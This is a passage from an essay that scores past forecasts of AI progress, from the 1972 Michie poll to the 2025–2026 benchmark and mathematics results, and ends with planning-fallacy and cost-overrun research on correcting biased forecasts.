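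| 20 to 50 years (32%) | 1992 to 2022 | Too optimistic by 4 to 34 years | Too optimistic by at least 4 years |
| More than 50 years (42%) | After 2022 | Correct, though some may have expected it much later | Not yet shown to be wrong |

On either view, about three in five respondents were too optimistic, because hardly anyone thinks AI had reached human level by the end of 2022. The size of the typical error is less certain. If the answers between 20 and 50 years were spread evenly, the median forecast was about 42 years, or 2014. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) puts the median at 50 years, or 2022, because respondents seem to have had only five options. She notes that someone who expected a wait of 35 years might have rounded it up to 50.

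If human-level AI arrived in 2026, 54 years after the 1972 forecasts, the median forecast was too optimistic by 4 to 12 years. The Tauri Group's reviewers allowed an error of 30% of the horizon, so they would have accepted a 50-year forecast made in 1972 even if the technology arrived as late as 2037. If human-level AI takes until 2060, that 50-year forecast will have been 38 years too early.

Grace also notes that the poll's median wait was longer than in almost every survey up to 2015, most of which gave 30 to 40 years. Since Dartmouth, then, researchers had not always predicted that human-level AI was 20 years away. Sixty-three people answered this question in the poll, while the collection of forecasts that people usually cite contains only 11 other forecasts from before 1980, so the optimists may have been the exceptions.

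Michie said little about how the poll was done, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran it himself. The respondents apparently did not say how confident they were. They also answered after 16 years of slow progress, so the poll can't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

Other evidence from the time also suggests that researchers thought human-level AI was far off. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from anything like human thought. Michie expected primitive but complete "working models" of an intelligent system fairly soon, but treated how much longer near-human ability would take as a separate question. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

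But saying that AI was far off could be convenient. Ten researchers, including Michie and McCarthy, met in Italy in 1972 to discuss the social effects of their work, and some claimed it was too early to speculate about those effects. Powell (2023) argues that this claim was disingenuous, and that they were putting off action on risks they had themselves predicted.

### Two winters and a boom

Funding had already begun to shrink in parts of the field. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text in the near future, and the government stopped funding the research. Lighthill (1973) surveyed the field for British research funders in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency also cut its AI spending around then. Many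 histories call this period the first "AI winter".

Not everyone in the field experienced a downturn in the mid-1970s. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson described the years from about 1975 to 1985 as boom times, and the computer designer Danny Hillis recalled explosive growth at MIT's laboratory in 1974. But according to the histories Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had begun to realise by the early to mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be. Forecasts that gave a date for it almost disappeared. The collection he examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's.

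The boom of the early 1980s was mostly in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. By 1986, one that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Sales of AI products and services grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes.

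Some of the publicity sounded like a forecast of human-level AI. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough as important as the Industrial Revolution, but the rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that when money was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another round of disappointment. That incentive to exaggerate could have made the field's forecasts too optimistic again.

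But researchers also remembered the earlier failures. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, while the boom was still growing. The panel's moderator, Drew McDermott, said that people who had been in the field for more than about four years were deeply uneasy. He urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public before high expectations ended in disaster. The panel was right to worry, because the market for expert systems shrank in the late 1980s. Investors and companies had been too optimistic about commercial products, but that is not evidence that researchers had again expected human-level AI too soon.

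### The collection behind the usual claim

Many later claims about AI forecasters rely on one collection of published predictions, assembled by researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that 95 of the 257 predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. If a forecaster gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger system, he used that date.

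They tested two popular beliefs about AI forecasters. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected this belief. The second is that AI is always about 20 years away. They found some support for it, since 34% of the predictions they classed as expert and 39% of the others were for 16 to 25 years ahead, though most predictions were for some other period.

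Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the similarity between the two groups that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting AI. But AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The "experts" also included Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article.

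Armstrong then compared the forecasters' predictions by occupation. The table separates researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who were trying to build human-level systems, from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

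Researchers trying to build human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. People who expect early success are more likely to choose such work, and doing it may also make them more hopeful. Either way, a collection with more forecasts from these researchers will look more optimistic, even if nobody changes their mind.

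The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version of 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a writer interested in the future of technology, conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but his total leaves 19.) One of the futurists had co-founded the institute that assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with other contacts would have found quite different forecasts.

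By 2012 only 15 of the 95 dated predictions had failed, and most of those 15 were made before the AI winter of the late 1980s. The collection therefore adds little evidence that the founders were too optimistic, and in 2012 it was too early to tell whether the futurists and Kruel's interviewees were too optimistic as well.

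## In which direction have AI forecasts erred since then?

Short-range AI forecasts made since about 2012 have missed in both directions, often at the same time. Experts on the board game Go underestimated computers in the same years that car companies overestimated them. Hundreds of these forecasts have passed their dates, so reviewers can score them without deciding when human-level AI will arrive. Longer-range forecasts can't be scored yet. In the expert poll *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), for example, the median answer gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050.

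### Go before 2016

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, many people thought computers would take much longer to beat the best players at Go, which has far more possible positions. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, who played Go, told the *New York Times* that year that it might take a hundred years or more. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. Nick Bostrom got about the same figure by extrapolating from the programs' recent progress.

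AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Hut was too pessimistic by about 80 years, and Coulom and Bostrom by about eight. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but lost 4–1. Bostrom's extrapolation from the trend failed because DeepMind changed the method. Earlier programs had judged a position mainly by playing out many partly random games from it, while AlphaGo also used neural networks that had learned from millions of positions.

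At least one Go forecast was too optimistic. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook bet $1,000 that a computer would beat John Tromp, a good amateur, by the end of 2010. Tromp won the deciding match but lost to a different program about a year later.

### Driverless cars

Early forecasts about self-driving cars were too pessimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over. Company leaders then made a series of overly optimistic forecasts.

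| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford built none and closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Almost none |
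| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin was about three years too optimistic about when the public could ride in self-driving cars in at least one place. Zimmer's error was much larger because he forecast how widely the cars would be used. A company can start a service in a suburb with wide roads and little rain once its cars are safe enough there. To carry most of a country's passengers, it also needs many more cars, permission from many more authorities and software that can handle snow.

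The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such claims absurd, and on January 1, 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, many of the form "no earlier than", which he has reviewed every New Year since. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even in just part of a major American city. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Its passengers sometimes have to walk a short way, so whether it meets his description is debatable. If it does, Brooks was too pessimistic by about eight years. Some of his other dates held up well. He expected the next big idea in AI to appear between 2023 and 2027, and he counted the language models behind ChatGPT as that idea.

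A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, which means the forecast was too pessimistic. So we can't tell from Brooks's scorecard whether he was too optimistic, except where he also named a latest date. Likewise, we can't tell from Brin's "within five years" whether he was too pessimistic. For driving as a whole, though, the well-known errors changed direction after 2004, then changed back with Brooks's 2018 forecast.

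### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods are now over. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, and radiologists were among the country's best-paid doctors.

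Hinton's forecast about performance was much less wrong than his advice about jobs. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for medical images. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the usual method and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. But radiologists spend much of their time on other tasks, such as talking to doctors and patients, and hospitals kept ordering more scans. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He still believed he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

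### The researchers' survey of 2016 and its repeat

All of these forecasts come from people who chose to make their views public. For a fairer sample, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared the median estimates with what had happened. Six milestones had arrived earlier than forecast and six were late, so he found no consistent error in either direction.

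Writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and explaining the moves in a game were among the tasks AI could do earlier than the researchers had forecast. AI missed the forecast dates for others, including folding laundry, answering a bank's phone calls and beating the best players of the video games *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds*. The researchers predicted the right year for poker (2019) and for a high school history essay (2023).

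But Alexander scored the survey after seven years, too early for the most distant forecasts to have failed, and two of the largest errors have appeared since.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

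In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2016 survey's median forecast was therefore about 26 years too pessimistic for the Putnam and at least 40 years too pessimistic for the theorems, although the survey had looked unbiased in 2023.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about twice as many respondents, most of them new. These respondents moved the date for the theorems 29 years earlier, but it was still about 11 years too late. They did worse than the first group on the other milestones. Alexander found that nine had arrived earlier than forecast and none later.

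None of the nine milestones could have arrived later than its median forecast, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander scored it in 2023. A better sign of pessimism is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If those odds had been right, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey, and respondents may have thought they had misunderstood those questions. That doesn't explain the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Because one program reached all five, they are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

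Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds right. If "hard but not impossible" sounds like six years, they will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's date moved three years later, half the six-year shift this habit alone would produce. Someone with the habit can be accurate once, when the true wait matches their usual answer, but will soon be too pessimistic.

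### Two forecasting tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a set of 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 whose answers were known by June 2023. For each question, Metaculus had combined its users' forecasts into a spread of possible values, and Prieto looked up the percentile at which the outcome fell. Across all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly from low to high percentiles, as they would be if the forecasts were unbiased.

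Despite the even spread overall, forecasters were too pessimistic about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and too optimistic about computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices, but that could have been chance. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with the outcome more often below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

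Prieto doubted that the questions that weren't about tests measured AI's effects well, which weakens the case for concluding that AI did better on tests than in the world. Some were about the Top500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others counted papers, and the number that appear in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT had been out for long.

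A larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

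| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Every outcome was better than the forecasters had expected. Better language models caused all four, so they are not four independent errors.

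The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

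Two simple rules, one to predict no change and the other to predict that the trend would continue, did better than the typical individual in the tournament. According to the institute, this was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters may have learned from such questions to expect little change, which would help explain why AI surprised them more.

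### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the coming year. Most of the 421 participants were junior people working in or near AI, and half of the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results, and the table shows the medians.

| Question | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
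|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the latest rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
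| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too pessimistic and one was too optimistic. These results slightly overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath by the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

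The errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified came partly from guesses about what companies would do. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores on Cybench because these would attract scrutiny. They also expected companies to train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, which often appeared first in the companies' announcements. Epoch AI thinks companies did train for it and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't come closer to 90%.

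The respondents' largest proportional error was on public concern about technology, which they overestimated about threefold. They also forecast only about half the actual revenue, although they were more convinced than almost anyone that AI would progress quickly. Some of the revenue error arose because the survey's starting figure was several months old. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

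They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They thought the ratings for hacking and autonomy were each more likely than not to rise from low to medium, and both did.

### Mathematics in 2026

At the end of 2024, AI Impacts ran another survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the survey the largest of its kind up to then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in about 2054. One example of such a problem was any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize.

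Less than two years later, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) dates the announcement to September 8, 2026. As many as 10,000 copies of the AI had reportedly worked on the problem together. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a proof of another, the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, and that a computer has checked the proof. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. Applying the Tauri Group's 30% margin to that forecast would have allowed any date from about 2045 to 2063.

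A much smaller panel, surveyed very shortly before the outcomes were known, did somewhat better. This was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, economists, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The table shows the experts' median forecasts.

| Question | Survey | Experts' forecast | What happened |
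|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | August–September 2025 | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | 2025 | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

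The first row comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The second comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with Todd's figure for the outcome. The programming forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the task-length forecast is in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The first row alone would prove little, because an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. The other three rows are harder to attribute to chance. The programming result is the weakest evidence of the three, because the 33% score was only five problems out of 15. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15.

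Todd, who writes about AI progress, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. In October 2026, he scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic, that AI experts had also expected too little, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

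Todd expected fast progress and still underestimated it. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and gave a Millennium solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His only forecast that may prove too high was that the leading companies' combined revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that the AI 2027 scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Yet even that scenario put the largest AI company's revenue for September 2026 at $38 billion, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

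### Company leaders and sceptics

The best-known forecasts by company leaders did worse than Todd's verdict suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades what it calls the loudest predictions, had settled five of 11 by September. Only the forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's on radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code.

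Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code is counted. He said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was plainly too optimistic for programmers worldwide. In October he said it had happened in most teams at Anthropic, which would make his forecast right for his own company almost to the month. Todd suggests reading "six months" from forecasters like him as six to 18 months. Musk's forecasts about cars would have needed a much larger correction.

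Sceptics made clear errors too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no system trained only on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect score in Luu's review, bet that no AI would reliably earn top grades in his exams before 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 earned an A on one of them, and Caplan wrote that he would probably lose the bet.

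According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The psychologist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus has correctly predicted several times that human-level AI would not arrive in the coming year.

Many other sceptical forecasts left no record. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that people now say they never doubted AI could do it. Nobody can score a forecast that its author has forgotten or denies, so the sceptics' record probably looks better than it was.

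### Jobs and the economy

Forecasts of AI's economic effects are harder to score, because many had no date or are not due yet. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation over perhaps a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could technically do, and did not forecast that employers would cut those jobs. The people who quoted the figure as a forecast of unemployment expected the technology to spread faster than it did. By 2025 the United States had over 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

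The clearest test covers only programming. In early 2025 the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and economists and AI researchers expected savings of nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers still believed afterward that it had saved them time. Far better tools have appeared since, so the result is weak evidence about programmers today, but all three groups expected too much of the tools available then.

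Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and so far it has had none. If anything, forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on whether American productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average during the 2020s. Gordon doubts it will, and the bet will be settled around the end of the decade.

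### Different forecasters or different questions?

Forecasters were more pessimistic about AI revenue, which measures use in the world, than about most benchmarks. This conflicts with a popular reading of the record, that AI beats expectations on tests and disappoints in the world. The share of work tasks that people do with AI doesn't fit that reading either.

The forecasts that were too optimistic mostly required AI to do a whole job without a person, as with driverless taxis, the replacement of radiologists and agents that join the workforce. An AI system that is right nine times in ten can be worth paying for if the customer corrects the tenth answer, but a driverless taxi has to handle the tenth case too. METR's programmers are an exception, since they worked alongside the AI and still expected too much of it. The pattern is also based on only a handful of famous claims.

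Who made the forecast also matters, but this is hard to separate from what the forecast was about, because company leaders mostly talked about replacing workers while the panels mostly answered questions about test scores and revenue. Where different groups answered the same question, as in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction by different amounts. Mathematics comes closest to allowing a direct comparison between the panels and people who make bold public claims. Schmidt and the forecasters of an Olympiad gold were right there, while the panels were too pessimistic. These two cases suggest that the question matters more than the forecaster, but they are too few to settle it.

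Some of the pessimism about benchmarks comes from how people choose the questions. Researchers build a new test when AI has nearly mastered the old ones, so scores start close to zero. LEAP's experts forecast 14% on the hard programming problems, so they could have been at most 14 points too optimistic but up to 86 points too pessimistic. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, so it could have been at most 12 points too pessimistic. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the 2025 survey on which people were too optimistic.

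Unresolved forecasts also distort the count, as in Lehmann's simulation. Researchers' forecast that AI would solve a major mathematics problem in 2054 became famous because AI solved one in 2026. If the same researchers were too optimistic about another milestone, nobody will know for decades. The Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias and overrepresents forecasts that were too optimistic, because forecasts usually attract attention by promising a great deal very soon.

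Forecasts by a whole panel for a fixed date avoid both problems once the date has passed. Panel forecasts for the end of 2025 were mixed on benchmarks, though too pessimistic on balance. They were much too pessimistic about revenue. But these forecasts cover only one year, and the same few companies' models produced nearly all the results.

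## Does correcting for past errors make the next forecast better?

If a forecaster keeps erring in the same direction, adjusting the next forecast to offset the average past error should make it more accurate. Researchers have tested such corrections on students' assignments, transport budgets and energy outlooks. The corrections removed most of the bias where it persisted, although individual forecasts still missed by as much as before. They usually made the forecasts worse where the bias changed.

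### Students who expected to finish early

People often expect to finish a task on schedule even though they know that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students at a Canadian university when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average they expected to take 34 days, but those who finished took more than 55. The students also predicted a date assuming that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and about half missed even that.

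In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, and only 7% were about earlier assignments. Most students could remember finishing something late, but they blamed causes that were more temporary and specific than the ones they gave for a friend's lateness.

The researchers then tested whether reminding students of their past timing would help. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, and described how that might happen.

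| Group | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Average miss in either direction (days) | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Applied the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference to the students' predictions until they had to apply it to the new task. Applying it removed the bias, but their predictions were still off by as much as the other students', because some were now too late instead of too early.

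The students said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise several days before it. Fully correcting their predictions to match this record of late finishes would therefore have made the predictions much too pessimistic. In another experiment, people who predicted when someone else would finish relied more on that person's history and overestimated how long the work would take.

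### Cost overruns that did not shrink

Planners of roads and railways have much more at stake than students, and far more past cases to learn from. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates when the decision to build was made. After adjusting for inflation, costs were on average 28% higher than estimated, and 86% of the projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

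The overruns did not decline significantly over about 70 years, whether the researchers dated projects by the decision to build (111 projects) or by completion (246). This is good evidence that the bias persisted, but it doesn't rule out some improvement. Overruns varied so much that, among the 111 projects, the average needed to fall by roughly 15 percentage points between the older and newer halves to be distinguishable from chance.

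Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying was the best explanation. They argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that a whole profession would not stay sincerely optimistic for 70 years. Planners who underestimate costs are more likely to get their projects approved. The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved intent. The student experiments also weaken the argument that honest planners would have learned from their errors, because the students had nothing to gain from a low estimate, knew their own record and still didn't use it.

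### Adding a standard allowance

Whether planners are lying or sincerely optimistic, someone else can correct their estimates. In reference class forecasting, an analyst collects similar finished projects, looks at how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new estimate accordingly. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists standard percentages for British officials to add when they have no better evidence. For transport, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set the allowance at 15% for roads and 40% for rail if the government would accept an even chance of an overrun, and higher if it wanted more certainty. In an example from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a rail project estimated at £4 billion needs another £1.6 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or another £2.7 billion to cut the risk of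 an overrun to 10%.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the government made the method compulsory in 2003. On average, they cost 5% more than budgeted, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects. About 62% of the newer projects stayed within budget, and the government had aimed for 50%.

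The earlier review covered other kinds of public project as well as transport, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Of the 39 newer projects, 35 were roads, which had always had smaller overruns. The newer budgets also already included the allowance, so they could be more accurate without any improvement in the planners' own estimates. If roads still cost 20% more than planners estimated, as in the 2002 sample, and officials added 15% to each estimate, the remaining overrun should be

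1.20 / 1.15 − 1 ≈ 4%.

Park found 4.7% for roads. The close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the allowance covered most of the difference because the planners were as optimistic as before.

It did not make the cost of a single project much easier to predict. The 39 projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, similar to that in Flyvbjerg's international sample.

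Park also compared the British projects with 68 in the United States, where planners used other methods. The American projects overran by 8% on average, and only 53% stayed within budgets that were supposed to give them a 70% chance of doing so. After Park raised the British budgets to the same 70% standard, the British projects came in 5% under budget on average. This difference supports the allowance, but the American overrun was also far below 38%, so much of the apparent British improvement may have had other causes. For roads alone, the difference between the countries was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.085). The study also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases before a project had a full design.

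### How an allowance can go wrong

Planners who know that officials will add 15% can cut a £100 million estimate to £87 million, so that the allowance just brings it back to £100 million. For this reason, Flyvbjerg expected the method to help less where planners misrepresented costs on purpose. Kahneman told Park that it should work there too, provided independent bodies checked the figures. The road results favour Kahneman's view, since planners do not seem to have lowered their estimates to offset the allowance. A large allowance may also encourage spending, because a contractor who knows the budget includes spare money has less reason to save it.

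Officials can also argue that their own project needs less correction than others. An LSE blog post says this happened with High Speed 2, a British railway whose estimated cost rose from £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020. Officials repeatedly kept the allowance low, arguing that they had already identified the relevant risks. The students similarly treated their past delays as exceptions.

The allowance is also an estimate and can be wrong. The British transport department later commissioned *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) from Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that holds Flyvbjerg's database. The update used a much larger sample and measured overruns against estimates that excluded any allowance for risk.

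| Type | Projects in 2004 | Allowance for an even chance, 2004 | Projects in 2020 | Median overrun, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 977 | 16% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 117 | 20% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 355 | 19% |

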